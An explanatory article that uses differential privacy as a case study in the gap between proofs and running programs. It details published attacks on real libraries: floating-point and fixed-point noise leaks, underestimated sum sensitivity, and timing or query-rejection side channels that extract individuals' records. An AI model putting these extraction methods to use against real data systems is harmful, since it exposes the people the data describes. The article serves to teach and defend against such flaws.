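# What broken differential privacy implementations teach about provable AI safety guarantees

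## What does a differential privacy guarantee say, and what does its proof assume?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the published result of a computation can reveal about any one person whose data it used. Four computer scientists introduced it in a 2006 conference paper, under the name "indistinguishability". Statistical agencies and technology companies have since built it into software that handles census returns, commuting patterns and browser telemetry. Typically, a program computes the true answer to a question, adds random noise and releases the noisy answer. A theorem determines how much noise is enough.

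The theorem applies to mathematical objects, but companies and census offices make public claims about programs running on machines. Many such programs have leaked more than their proofs allow, even though the proofs were correct. Proving an AI system safe also requires applying a theorem to a running program, and the long public record of differential privacy shows how this can go wrong.

### The definition

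Take a hospital with a table of patients, one row each, and an analyst who wants to know how many of them have diabetes. A *mechanism* is a randomized algorithm that answers such a query. *Neighbouring datasets* are two tables that differ in one person's record. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the 2006 paper, call a mechanism M ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

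Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(x′) ∈ S).

The probabilities come only from M's coin flips; the data stay fixed. Since x and x′ can trade places, the inequality holds in both directions, so adding or removing Alice's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. The value of ε (epsilon) is a policy choice. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data, so the result is perfectly private but useless. The permitted factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 3.

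Suppose a snoop uses a statistical test on the output to guess whether Alice is in the table, and the test answers yes 5% of the time when she is not. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020) point out in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* that the test can then answer yes at most e^ε × 5% of the time when she is. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so the limit is just under 14%. At ε = 3 the limit reaches 100%, so this bound no longer protects anyone.

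"Differ in one person's record" can mean that one table has an extra person's record, or that the tables are the same size and one person's record replaces another's. A replacement amounts to one removal plus one addition, so a mechanism that is ε-differentially private under the first definition is only guaranteed to be 2ε-differentially private under the second. Dwork and her co-authors used replacement in 2006 and switched to addition and removal for the journal version. Both definitions are valid, but readers need to know which one a stated ε refers to in order to interpret it.

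The definition also deliberately allows some inferences about individuals. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a study finds that smoking is associated with lung disease, and a reader who already knows that Alice smokes concludes that she is at high risk. Alice may well mind, but the reader would have drawn the same conclusion if she had stayed out of the study. Differential privacy permits this inference because it limits only what her own record adds.

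Many deployed systems use a looser version with a second parameter, δ (delta):

Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ.

Roughly, δ is the probability that the loss of privacy exceeds ε. Another example from the same paper shows why δ has to be tiny. In it, a mechanism publishes each patient's full record with probability one in a thousand. Adding or removing Alice changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most 0.001, so the mechanism satisfies the looser definition with δ = 0.001, even at ε = 0. Yet if it is run on a million patients, it publishes the full records of about a thousand of them. This is why the usual advice is to make δ far smaller than one divided by the number of people.

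This mechanism fails the strict definition at every ε. An output that contains Alice's record has zero probability when she is absent and positive probability when she is present, so the ratio of the two is infinite. A single such output violates the inequality, however rare it is, so two distributions can be arbitrarily close by ordinary statistical measures and still violate it.

### Noise for one count

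How much noise a query needs depends on its *sensitivity*, the most that its true answer can change between neighbouring datasets:

Δf = max |f(x) − f(x′)|, over all neighbouring x and x′.

The sensitivity of a count is 1, because one person changes the total by at most 1. The sensitivity of a sum of salaries is the largest salary that could appear, so a program has to cap each salary before adding them up.

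The *Laplace mechanism* releases f(x) + Y, where Y is random noise with density

h(y) = (1/2λ) · exp(−|y|/λ), with λ = Δf/ε.

The curve peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, with standard deviation λ√2. The formula doesn't include the size of the table, so a count over a million patients gets the same noise as a count over a hundred, but its relative error is much smaller.

Alice has diabetes, and the hospital has 100 diabetic patients without her and 101 with her. At ε = 1, the scale λ is 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and the published answer lies within 3 of the truth 95% of the time. With Alice in the table, the published number is 101 or higher half the time. Without her, the noise has to be at least 1 for that to happen, which has probability ½ · e^(−1), or 18.4%. The ratio of these two probabilities is exactly e, about 2.718, which is the largest ratio that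 ε = 1 allows. An observer who began with even odds on Alice's presence and learns that the number was 101 or higher can raise that belief to 73%. An output of exactly 100.5 is equally likely with or without Alice, so the observer learns nothing about her from it.

Real analysts ask more than one question, and the privacy losses add up. An analyst who could ask the same question a thousand times, with fresh noise each time, could average the answers to reveal the true count. Dwork and colleagues prove that mechanisms with losses ε₁, ε₂ and so on are together differentially private with the sum of those losses, even when the analyst picks each question after seeing the earlier answers. This property, *composition*, lets an operator set a total *privacy budget* and refuse any query that would exceed it. If ten counts split a budget of ε = 1 equally, each gets 0.1, and the standard deviation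 of each answer rises from 1.4 to about 14. Losses also add up across operators who never coordinate, so if two hospitals each publish at ε, a patient of both has a guarantee of 2ε.

A second property, *post-processing*, means that further computation on a released noisy answer causes no additional privacy loss, as long as it makes no new use of the data. Anyone may round the 99.2 to 99, or turn a negative count into zero. Kifer and colleagues base a software design on this property. One layer reads the data and computes exact answers along with their sensitivities, a second adds the noise and tracks the privacy budget, and a third, ideally on a different server, does everything else without access to the raw table. A bug in the third layer can therefore make the answers wrong without leaking private data.

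### The proof and its six premises

The proof for the Laplace mechanism takes a few lines. Fix neighbouring datasets x and x′ and a possible output z. The mechanism outputs z on x exactly when the noise equals z − f(x), so the density of the output at z is h(z − f(x)). Compare that with the density on x′:

h(z − f(x)) / h(z − f(x′)) = exp((|z − f(x′)| − |z − f(x)|) / λ)

≤ exp(|f(x) − f(x′)| / λ)

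≤ exp(Δf/λ) = e^ε.

The constant 1/2λ cancels in the first line. The second line uses the triangle inequality, and the third uses the definition of sensitivity and the choice λ = Δf/ε. Since the bound holds at every z, integrating over any set S gives the inequality in the definition of differential privacy.

This argument is correct, but it is about an *idealized model*, the mathematical object that a theorem describes, rather than the program that runs. The conclusion applies to the program only if the program meets the six conditions that the proof needs, called its *premises*.

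1. The noise comes from a continuous Laplace distribution. This enters with the formula for h, which gives every real number a positive density. Susag and Hsu (2026), in *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit*, describe what programs do instead: they draw a uniform number from a finite set and pass it through a computed logarithm, which can yield only finitely many noise values.

2. The addition f(x) + Y is exact. This enters where the output's density is simply h, shifted by f(x) and otherwise unchanged.

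3. The number used for Δf really is an upper bound, for every neighbouring pair and not only for typical ones. This enters in the last inequality. If the true sensitivity is twice the assumed one, the true loss is 2ε.

4. The observer cannot predict the randomness. This enters with the symbol Pr. Anyone who can reconstruct Y can subtract it and read off f(x).

5. The observer sees the output and nothing else. This enters with the set S, which ranges over outputs. The time that the program took to answer is not a member of S.

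6. The surrounding code touches the data only through the mechanism, and charges every use to the budget. The calculation above never uses this premise. It enters when composition and post-processing extend the result from one noisy count to a whole system.

All six assumptions have failed in real software. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) lists floating-point flaws, insecure randomness, miscalculated sensitivities and data-dependent code around the mechanism among the recurring causes, and Kifer and colleagues add timing.

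Engineers know that some premises are false in every deployment, and Premise 4 is the clearest case. Garfinkel and Leclerc (2020), then at the US Census Bureau, estimated in *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* that protecting the person and household tables of the 2020 census would take about 90 terabytes of random bytes, for data that fit in a few tens of gigabytes. They planned to produce these bytes with a cryptographic pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a long stream. Strictly, the textbook guarantee does not hold for such a program, because the definition puts no limit on the observer's computing power, and an observer with unlimited power could in principle search for the seed. Somebody noticed this gap between theorem and program and closed it by changing the theorem. The revised theorem gives a slightly different guarantee,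 which holds against observers with limited computing power, an assumption cryptographers routinely make.

The same census system also departs from premise 6, this time as a matter of policy, because the Bureau had to publish a modest set of statistics without noise. Garfinkel and Leclerc therefore state that the system as a whole is not differentially private end to end, and that its guarantee is weaker than the pure one but still precise. This differs from a program whose developers wrongly believe the premise holds.

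### Why computers do not add real numbers

Premises 1 and 2 concern real numbers, but most programs use *floating-point arithmetic* instead. A floating-point number consists of a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, so only finitely many such numbers exist. They form an uneven grid. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a toy system that keeps three binary digits, in which the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two. From 1 to 7, its numbers are 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, then 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, then 4, 5, 6, 7.

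The common 64-bit floating-point format keeps 53 significant binary digits. The gap between adjacent numbers it can represent is about 2 × 10^(−16) just above 1 and about 10^(−10) near a million. It cannot represent 0.1 exactly, so a computer using this format stores a nearby number instead.

The sum or product of two grid points is usually not on the grid either, so the processor rounds it. The IEEE 754 standard, which most processors follow, requires the basic operations to return the exact result, rounded. Each single error is therefore as small as the grid allows and is the same every time. But the error in a chain of operations depends on their order, so (A + B) + C may not equal A + (B + C). In the toy system, 4 + 0.375 = 4.375 rounds back to 4, and adding 0.375 again still gives 4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.75, and 4 + 0.75 = 4.75 rounds to 5.

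In most scientific computing, such errors are negligible compared with the uncertainty of the measurements. In differential privacy, they can violate the guarantee, because its inequality must hold for each output separately, down to the last digit the program releases.

### Terms from software verification

Software verification, the field that proves programs correct, has long been concerned with the gap between a theorem and a running program. In this field, a *specification* is the formal statement of the property to be proved. For differential privacy, it is the inequality, together with a choice of neighbours and of ε. A proof establishes only what its specification states, so the guarantee doesn't cover the inference about Alice's lungs, however careful the mathematics.

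The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved correct. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system for running code that comes with its own safety proof. The system's trusted computing base is the specification and a small C program that checks proofs. The specification is easy to overlook, but only a person can judge whether it captures what people wanted, because the checker confirms only that a program meets it.

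A larger case is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart) with a machine-checked proof that reaches down to its C code. Its developers' *What the Proofs Assume* lists what falls outside the *verification boundary*, the line between the code that the proofs cover and the code that users take on trust. The list includes about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of startup code, the hardware itself, and *side channels*, which are observable effects of a computation that the specification leaves out. The kernel's proof that secrets do not leak covers storage inside the kernel but not timing.

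"Assumptions are not limitations or problems," the developers write, because with an exhaustive list, a sceptical reviewer has to check only a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. That seems right, as long as the list really is exhaustive. But they concede on the same page that for one part of the proof, on how the kernel itself uses memory, the reader has to trust them to have found all the necessary conditions, because the proof checker does not force them to.

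A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim. No algorithm can decide whether arbitrary code is differentially private, so a sound checker must reject some programs that are differentially private. Kifer and colleagues give this loss of flexibility as one reason deployed systems had not used the existing provable platforms. In an *audit*, the auditor runs the program many times on neighbouring datasets and looks for outputs that are much more likely on one than on the other. A clear enough difference refutes the claimed ε, but finding none does not prove it, because the inequality covers every pair of neighbours and every output, and the auditor has tried only a few.

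### Why differential privacy makes a good test case

The definition of differential privacy has been stable since 2006, apart from the variants above, whereas arguments about whether a system is safe often stall on what "safe" means. Once the neighbours, ε and δ are specified, a suspected leak either violates the inequality or does not. The basic proofs are short enough for a student to check in an afternoon. So when a program built on the Laplace mechanism leaks more than ε, investigators don't need to suspect the theorem and can start by checking its premises.

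The code is often public too. Older methods of protecting statistics depended partly on secrecy, and the Census Bureau never released the details of the data swapping it adopted in 1990. A differentially private system stays private even when everyone can read its source code, so the Bureau could publish what it ran in a 2018 rehearsal for the census. Garfinkel and Leclerc report that this system had 62,572 lines of Python and 516 lines of configuration files, compared with three lines for the proof above.

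According to Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, the US Census Bureau has shared commuting data under differential privacy since 2008, through a tool named OnTheMap, and also used the method for publications from the 2020 census. NIST, the US standards institute, called differential privacy a relatively mature technology in March 2025, when it issued final guidelines for evaluating such guarantees, though it also complained of a lack of standards. This official use may now end, because in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered that noise "shall not be used for any statistical product" of the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis, as quoted in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. Dwork attributes the order to political interest and says it has no scientific merit.

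The record of known failures may be incomplete, because a noisy count from a broken program looks just like one from a sound program. Garfinkel and Leclerc list such hidden failure among the things that differential privacy shares with cryptography. People found the known failures by looking for them, mostly in open code, and nobody knows how many others exist in closed systems.

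## How does rounding break a proof that is correct over the real numbers?

A program that adds Laplace noise to a count usually draws a random number u between 0 and 1, computes −ln u, multiplies it by the scale λ, and gives the result a random sign. Over the real numbers, this produces exactly the Laplace distribution. On a computer, premises 1 and 2 (continuous noise and exact addition) are false, and an example small enough to work out by hand shows how that breaks the guarantee.

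### A computer with nine random numbers

Suppose a hospital counts its patients with a rare disease. The count is 0 without Alice and 1 with her. At ε = 1, the scale λ is also 1. Suppose also that the hospital's computer can draw only nine values of u, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and rounds every result to three significant digits. The noise then has 18 possible values, nine positive and nine negative, each with probability 1/18.

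| u | Size of the noise | Outputs if the count is 0 | Outputs if the count is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30, −2.30 | 3.30, −1.30 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.61, −1.61 | 2.61, −0.610 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.20, −1.20 | 2.20, −0.200 |
| 0.4 | 0.916 | 0.916, −0.916 | 1.92, 0.0840 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693, −0.693 | 1.69, 0.307 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.511, −0.511 | 1.51, 0.489 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.357, −0.357 | 1.36, 0.643 |
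| 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.223, −0.223 | 1.22, 0.777 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.105, −0.105 | 1.10, 0.895 |

No number appears in both of the last two columns, so anyone with this table can tell from any number the computer publishes whether Alice is in the data.

A count of 0 produces the output 1.61 when u is 0.2. A count of 1 could produce it only with noise of 0.61, which no available u gives, since 0.5 gives 0.693 and 0.6 gives 0.511. So 1.61 has probability 1/18 without Alice and zero with her. The theorem bounds the ratio of these probabilities by e, but here the ratio is infinite. True Laplace noise would make this output e times more likely with Alice than without her, because 1.61 is closer to 1 than to 0. A statistician who trusted the theorem would therefore lean towards thinking she was there, when the output proves that she was not.

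A real computer can draw far more values of u, so its two sets of outputs overlap, but only in part, because the logarithm spaces the noise values unevenly. If the noise values were evenly spaced and 1 were a multiple of the gap between them, shifting them all by 1 would land them on the same points, but with uneven spacing most of them land elsewhere.

Filling in the missing noise values would repair premise 1 but not premise 2. Even if the toy computer could draw every three-digit noise value, only a count of 0 could produce 0.0843. A count of 1 would need noise of −0.9157, which has four digits. The nearest available values, −0.915 and −0.916, give 0.085 and 0.084. An output of 0.0843 would therefore still prove that Alice was absent.

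### Why a tiny error does not cause a tiny violation

Numerical analysts usually judge an approximation by its distance from the exact value. The toy computer's noise values are good approximations by that standard, since each is within 0.005 of the exact logarithm.

Differential privacy depends on the ratio of an output's probabilities on two datasets. Rounding moves a little probability only a tiny distance, from one number to the next representable one, but this can leave the first number with zero probability on one dataset while the other dataset can still produce it.

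Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, gives an example with whole numbers. A program adds noise that is always even to a count. An odd output then means an odd count, so anyone trying to decide between 100 and 101 can tell from the output. Making the noise a thousand times larger would ruin the accuracy and still reveal whether the count was odd.

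The looser definition with δ does not help either, because δ would have to be at least the total probability of the outputs that only one dataset can produce. In the toy example that total is 1.

Rounding would be harmless if it caused only a small relative error in each output's probability. If every probability were within 0.1% of its ideal value, the ratio between an output's probabilities on two datasets could exceed e^ε by only about 0.2%, which is equivalent to raising ε by 0.002. Mironov's proposed repair, the snapping mechanism, has a proof that bounds the error in this way. The standard recipe has no such bound, although each of its arithmetic steps is very accurate.

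### The attack on Laplace noise

In 2012, four general-purpose systems for differentially private computation were publicly available: PINQ, Airavat, Fuzz and GUPT. They differed in programming language and design, but all used some version of the recipe above, and Mironov's attack applied to all four. (Airavat's code had only a placeholder where the noise generator should have been, so Mironov filled it with the library that its developers had used in their own measurements.)

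Mironov compared the noisy outputs for true answers of 0 and 1 at ε = 1/3. He found that the second 64-bit floating-point number above 1.5 could come only from a true answer of 1, and the third only from a true answer of 0, even though both numbers round to 1.5 at 14 decimal places.

Mironov called such an output a "smoking gun" and measured how often one appears. At scales λ up to 3, the probability never fell below 35%, and at the smallest scales it was close to 100%. Mironov then set ε to one millionth and compared two datasets whose true answers were 100 and 101. Under the theorem, a single answer can shift an observer's odds by a factor of at most 1.000001. When the program ran, a single answer ruled out the wrong dataset almost 40% of the time.

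A privacy budget therefore gives no protection against this attack. An analyst can ask each question at a tiny ε, stay within almost any budget and learn just as much. Mironov demonstrated this on PINQ by asking how many records began with each possible character. Every count up to some upper bound was initially a candidate. Each noisy answer eliminated about 40% of the wrong candidates, so about 20 answers would reduce 18,000 candidates to one. The attack then extended each prefix that occurred in the data by one character and repeated the process. It recovered a whole database of 18,000 records in fewer than 1,000 queries, with a total ε below 10^(−6).

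This attacker needs to know how the program generates its noise and needs permission to ask counting queries, which such systems are built to answer, but doesn't need to know anything about the records beforehand. The simpler task of telling two neighbouring datasets apart requires knowing the two candidate answers. That assumption is fair because differential privacy is supposed to protect Alice even from someone who knows every other record.

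The theorem states premise 1 explicitly by naming a continuous distribution, but premise 2 is only implied by a plus sign. The developers of Fuzz and GUPT had already taken measures against leaks through running time, so they knew that a program can reveal more than its proof considers. Their systems still leaked information through the published number.

Mironov's evidence was measurements and a heuristic analysis. In 2026, Susag and Hsu gave the first formal proof that a floating-point Laplace program violates ε-differential privacy. Their tool computes the exact probability of each output. This is feasible because they use 16-bit numbers, so u has only 2,048 possible values. For true answers of 0 and 1, the tool found an output that was possible for one but not the other. The violation appeared with all three implementations of the logarithm they tested, two of which always return the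 correctly rounded result, so a more accurate logarithm would not have prevented it.

### Gaussian noise and model training

Developers who train machine-learning models under differential privacy generally use Gaussian noise, which is drawn from a bell curve. Several papers had suggested that Gaussian noise might have the same flaw. *Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the first attack.

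Mironov's method doesn't carry over directly, because many Gaussian samplers combine two uniform random numbers and produce two noise values, s₁ and s₂, at once. In one common design, the polar method, exact arithmetic would make

exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2) · R²

a whole number, where R is the number of steps into which the random number generator divides the interval from 0 to 1. An attacker who knows s₂ and has two candidates for the true answer can subtract each candidate from the published number. This gives two possible values of s₁, and the attacker checks which one makes the expression a whole number. Because rounding blurs the test, Jin and colleagues also tried 50 neighbouring floating-point values on each side. Sometimes both candidates passed, or neither did, and the attacker had to guess.

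The attacker can learn s₂ when a program releases several noisy numbers in a row, as model training does. Attacking the sampler in the Go programming language doesn't require that. Nearly all of the sampler's noise values are a whole number times one of 128 constants listed in its source code, so the attacker divides by each constant. In tests on a count that was either 0 or 1, the attack on Go reached a definite answer at least 76% of the time, and at least 99% of those answers were right.

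Jin and colleagues then attacked Opacus, Facebook's library for private model training. At each step, the training program computes how a small batch of examples should change the model's parameters, adds Gaussian noise to this *gradient* and updates the model with the result. The attacker saw the noisy gradient, knew two candidate batches that differed in one image, and had to identify which batch the program had used. The model, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, had 26,010 parameters, so the attacker could test 26,010 noisy numbers for every batch.

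The attacker guessed correctly up to 92.56% of the time, against 50% for random guessing, when every image in one batch showed the same digit, from 1 to 9, and the other batch had a zero in place of one of them. When the batches contained a mixture of digits and differed in one ordinary image, the attack did no better than chance, because the two gradients were too close together. A batch of identical digits is artificial, so the result is weak evidence about the risk to a typical training example. But the guarantee covers every pair of neighbours, so one such pair is enough to refute it. The attack also became more successful as ε fell, although a smaller ε is supposed to give stronger privacy.

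Premise 1 also failed here, with a Gaussian distribution instead of a Laplace one, even though the danger had been in the literature for nine years.

### Fixed-point noise

The problem can also occur without the uneven grids of floating-point numbers. Mironov noted that fixed-point algorithms, whose numbers are evenly spaced, were immune to the 2012 attack. But Fu and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*, found that some fixed-point systems fail in another way. These systems use secure multi-party computation, in which several servers work on data split into secret shares so that no server sees the data itself.

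The systems draw noise at scale 1, round it to the grid and then multiply it by the scale they need. If that scale is 3, the noise can take only every third value on the grid. Two true answers then share no possible output unless they differ by a multiple of three grid steps. A scale of 2 gives Mironov's example of even noise.

At a scale of 4, the last two binary digits of the noise are always zero, so the last two digits of the published number are those of the true answer. Here too, more noise makes the leak worse, because a larger scale leaves wider gaps between the possible noise values.

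Fu and Wang tested two published designs, Orchard and DP-BREM+. Their attack succeeded almost every time when the scale was 2 or more, which for a single count means an ε of 0.5 or less. The attacker had to know the scale and both candidate datasets, but the datasets no longer had to be artificial. It was enough to remove one random record from real data. Neither system's public code contained the noise sampler its paper described, so Fu and Wang built the samplers themselves from the papers. Their results are therefore evidence about the designs rather than about a running service.

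The proofs for these designs assumed unlimited precision, so premise 1 had failed once more, 14 years after Mironov's paper.

### Sums that change by more than the proof allows

Even perfect noise would not be enough if premise 3 failed, because the scale of the noise depends on the sensitivity Δf. Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022) found in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* that essentially all the libraries used the sensitivity that a sum has in exact arithmetic, but computed the sum in finite arithmetic, where one person's record can change the total by far more.

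The three-digit computer can show this too, by adding eleven values one after another, each between 10.4 and 10.6. Replacing one person's value changes the true sum by at most 0.2. Ten values of 10.4 add up to exactly 104. An eleventh value of 10.4 brings the total to 114.4, which rounds to 114, but replacing it with 10.6 brings the total to 114.6, which rounds to 115. The computed sum changes by 1, five times the proof's bound, so noise calibrated for ε gives a guarantee of 5ε at best.

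Casacuberta and colleagues constructed a table for 64-bit floating-point arithmetic with 2^30 (about a billion) records and no value larger than 1. Adding or removing one person should therefore change the sum by at most 1. The first half of the records are all 1s, which bring the running total to 2^29. At that size, neighbouring floating-point numbers are 2^(−23) apart. The remaining records alternate between a positive value slightly larger than half this gap and a negative value slightly smaller than half of it in magnitude. Adding the positive value rounds the total up by a whole gap, and adding the negative one leaves it unchanged, so each pair raises the total by that gap when it should almost cancel out. After 2^28 pairs, the total is too high by about 32.

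Removing one of the 1s at the beginning keeps the running total just below 2^29, where the gap is half as wide, and the same pairs cancel out. This one record changes the computed sum by 33 instead of 1, so a program advertised as providing ε = 1 provides ε = 33 at best.

Casacuberta and colleagues tested a mechanism with a claimed ε of 0.5. They guessed which of two datasets had produced each output by checking only whether the output was above a threshold, and they were wrong in 3 of 20,000 runs. If the mechanism had satisfied ε = 0.5 and the two datasets were equally likely beforehand, any such test would have been right at most 62% of the time.

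No real payroll looks like the constructed table, but some query systems let analysts apply their own function to each record before adding up the results. In those systems, a few lines of code can turn a real table into the constructed one, with one person's secret bit determining whether the crucial 1 is present. The attacker also needs the target's user number and a table sorted by user number. Casacuberta and colleagues consider the threat less immediate for statistics that an agency publishes once, with no outside queries.

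Switching from floating-point numbers to integers does not by itself fix premise 3. When a total exceeds the largest integer the computer can store, it normally wraps around to the smallest, so adding one person's data can change the total by the whole range. Casacuberta and colleagues used this to attack IBM's library, diffprivlib, which summed in integers but added noise in floating-point arithmetic.

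Every statement of the theorem includes Δf, so premise 3 had been written down. In 2012 Mironov warned that rounding could break it and gave an example in which changing one input by 1 changed the computed sum by 129. The warning went "mostly unnoticed", according to Casacuberta and colleagues. They also point out a weakness in the example, whose inputs ranged so widely that a library would have added ample noise anyway. Mironov suggested Kahan summation, a more careful way of adding numbers, but Casacuberta and colleagues show that a single rounding can still break the premise.

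Of the libraries they attacked, only OpenDP, an open-source project they all belonged to, warned users about these problems. They found the flaw while writing proofs for OpenDP's own algorithms. Those proofs had to cover the sum that the program computes, so they could no longer rely on the textbook value of Δf.

### What the libraries have changed

Casacuberta and colleagues told the maintainers of the affected libraries before publishing, and all the maintainers said they were working on the problem. OpenDP began revising its summation code. Opacus's developers proposed a mitigation after hearing from Jin and colleagues, and the library now has a "secure mode" for generating noise. Google's library draws noise from a discrete distribution and rounds to a fixed grid.

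Some of the earlier fixes were not enough. In *Precision-based attacks and interval refining*, Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues (2022) found that about a quarter of outputs at ε = 1 still revealed which dataset produced them in diffprivlib, OpenDP and the related library SmartNoise Core. Jin and colleagues showed that some discrete samplers leak information through their running time.

*Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (Kalinin and Pagh, 2026) concludes that the mitigations in diffprivlib, OpenDP and Opacus make floating-point programs more robust but do not remove the mismatch between continuous mechanisms and finite computers. It also lists finite-precision failures in two mechanisms that choose among options instead of publishing a noisy number. Researchers reported one in 2020 in the exponential mechanism, which picks an option at random and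 favours those with high scores, and the other in 2025 in Noisy Max, which adds noise to each option's score and picks the option with the highest result.

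## What leaks through channels the definition does not mention?

The rounding attacks extract the secret from the published number. But a program can publish a number with exactly the right distribution and still reveal whether Alice is in the data because, contrary to premise 5, observers of real systems usually see more than the official output.

In *Differential Privacy Under Fire*, Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan (2011) considered an analyst who queries a private database over a network. This analyst can't touch the machine, measure its power consumption or run another program alongside the query, but still sees the noisy answer, when it arrives, and whether the system accepts the query.

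### Queries that take longer when Alice is present

PINQ and Airavat, two of the systems that Mironov later attacked, let analysts write their own code. The system runs this code on each record, sums the results and adds noise. Suppose an analyst submits code that returns 0 for every record, but pauses for one second if the record is Alice's and shows diabetes. The true answer is 0 whatever the table contains, so the published answer is pure noise with the same distribution on every dataset, and the query is perfectly private by the definition. But the analyst can tell from the query's running time whether the table lists Alice as diabetic.

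Haeberlen and colleagues confirmed this timing leak on PINQ. They took a sample program that counts lines of text containing a semicolon and changed it to run a computation lasting several seconds whenever it reached a line with a chosen string. For Airavat, they argued from the published design. Airavat's developers had acknowledged the leak but said it could transmit information only very slowly. Haeberlen and colleagues accept this defence when analysts are merely careless. It fails against a malicious analyst, because even a single bit is too much if it reveals Alice's diagnosis.

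Cutting off slow code is not enough to stop the attack. An analyst who knows the exact number of records can make the code take two milliseconds on every record except Alice's, where it stops immediately, and then check whether the total running time is slightly shorter than expected. The code can also fill memory when it processes her record, so that the clean-up slows down the rest of the query.

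Forbidding arbitrary code is not enough either. CHORUS, a library that Uber released, accepts only a restricted form of SQL, the standard database language, and passes a rewritten query to an ordinary database. In *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization*, Boenisch, Munz and colleagues (2021) built a working query tool from CHORUS and attacked it through the database's shortcuts. When a query joins several conditions with AND, the database stops checking a record at the first false one. If an analyst asks for records where the social security number is Alice's, AND the disease is diabetes, AND a third condition holds that requires a slow scan of the whole table, the database runs that scan only if Alice has diabetes.

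SQL also has an explicit if-then construction, which Boenisch and colleagues used to recover full last names from a test database. They tried random user numbers until a slow response confirmed that one existed, then found the length of that user's last name and each of its letters. Since each query used an ε of one ten-millionth, a total budget of 1 allowed ten million queries. A minimum ε per query would have slowed the attack without preventing it. Uber's internal version may have handled queries differently, so the result applies to the published library as an outsider would reasonably have used it.

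### Noise that takes longer to draw

Timing can also reveal the noise itself. To avoid the floating-point attacks, some developers switched to discrete noise, which takes only whole-number values. Kerschbaum, Lee and Wu (2025) note in *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Near-Linear Deterministic Time* that this repair introduced a new threat. Jin and colleagues found that in two implementations of discrete noise, the average running time rose linearly with the size of the noise. One simulates tosses of a biased coin until the first head and derives the size of the noise from the number of tosses. The other, in Google's library, uses a binary search that needs more steps to reach large values because they are less likely.

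The designers of the coin-tossing sampler attributed the variation in its running time to a step that discards some candidate values, and concluded that the variation "reveals nothing about the accepted candidate". They were right about the discarding step, but the time spent on coin tosses does reveal something about the accepted candidate.

Suppose the hospital has 100 diabetic patients without Alice and 101 with her, and it publishes 103. The noise was 3 if she is absent and 2 if she is present, so an observer who can tell from the running time that the noise had size 2 knows that she is there. The observer can't tell from the time whether the noise was positive or negative, but noise of −2 would mean a true count of 105, and the observer already knows that the count is 100 or 101. No whole number is equally far from 100 and 101, so the exact size of the noise always reveals whether Alice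 is present.

Even a rough estimate of the noise's size breaks the guarantee. Any published count of 101 or more is e^ε times as likely with Alice in the data as without her, which is the most the definition allows. For such a count, the noise is also smaller if she is present, so a short running time is further evidence that she is. The combined evidence from the count and the running time therefore exceeds the limit, however weakly the time depends on the noise.

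It is less clear how much an attacker gains in practice. Jin and colleagues computed noisy sums of credit amounts, capped at 5,000 per person, and tried to distinguish a dataset in which one person's amount was 5,000 from one in which it was 0. Their attack used both the published sum and the running time. It was right 69.15% of the time at ε = 1, and its success rate rose with ε to a maximum of 99.65% in tests that went up to ε = 10.

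These percentages are weak evidence of a timing leak. An observer who ignores the time and picks whichever true sum is nearer to the published one is right with probability 1 − ½ · e^(−ε/2). That is 69.7% at ε = 1 and 99.66% at ε = 10, so the attack did no better than this rule. It succeeded so often at ε = 10 because the mechanism adds little noise there. The measured relationship between time and noise is better evidence of a leak.

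The measurements also came from favourable conditions, on a processor core running nothing else. Jin and colleagues note that the attack works only if the rest of the query does not vary in duration by much more than the sampler does. They add that it suits a single published number rather than model training, where an observer sees only the combined time of many draws.

### Shared variables, budgets and refusals

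Systems such as PINQ rely on the assumption that if the analyst's code returns 0 or 1 for each record, one person can change the sum by at most 1. Haeberlen and colleagues broke this bound with a variable that the code shares between records. The code returns 0 until it reaches Alice's record, then sets the variable and returns 1 for that record and every later one. If 5,000 records follow hers, her presence raises the true answer from 0 to 5,001, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 is too small to hide that. Here the published number itself violates the inequality, because the assumed sensitivity was wrong (premise 3).

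The privacy budget can leak data too. While a query runs, PINQ calculates how much of the budget it uses. An analyst can submit code that runs an extra query, using more of the budget, only if it finds Alice's record. The analyst can then check the remaining budget, which depends on whether the code found her record and has no noise added.

Airavat is immune to this attack because it calculates how much of the privacy budget a query will use before running it. It also stops the analyst's code from writing to shared variables. But when the code tries to, Airavat rejects the whole query as not differentially private. An analyst can therefore write code that makes the attempt only on Alice's record, so that a rejection reveals she is in the table. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest stopping the code for that one record, substituting a default value and letting the query finish.

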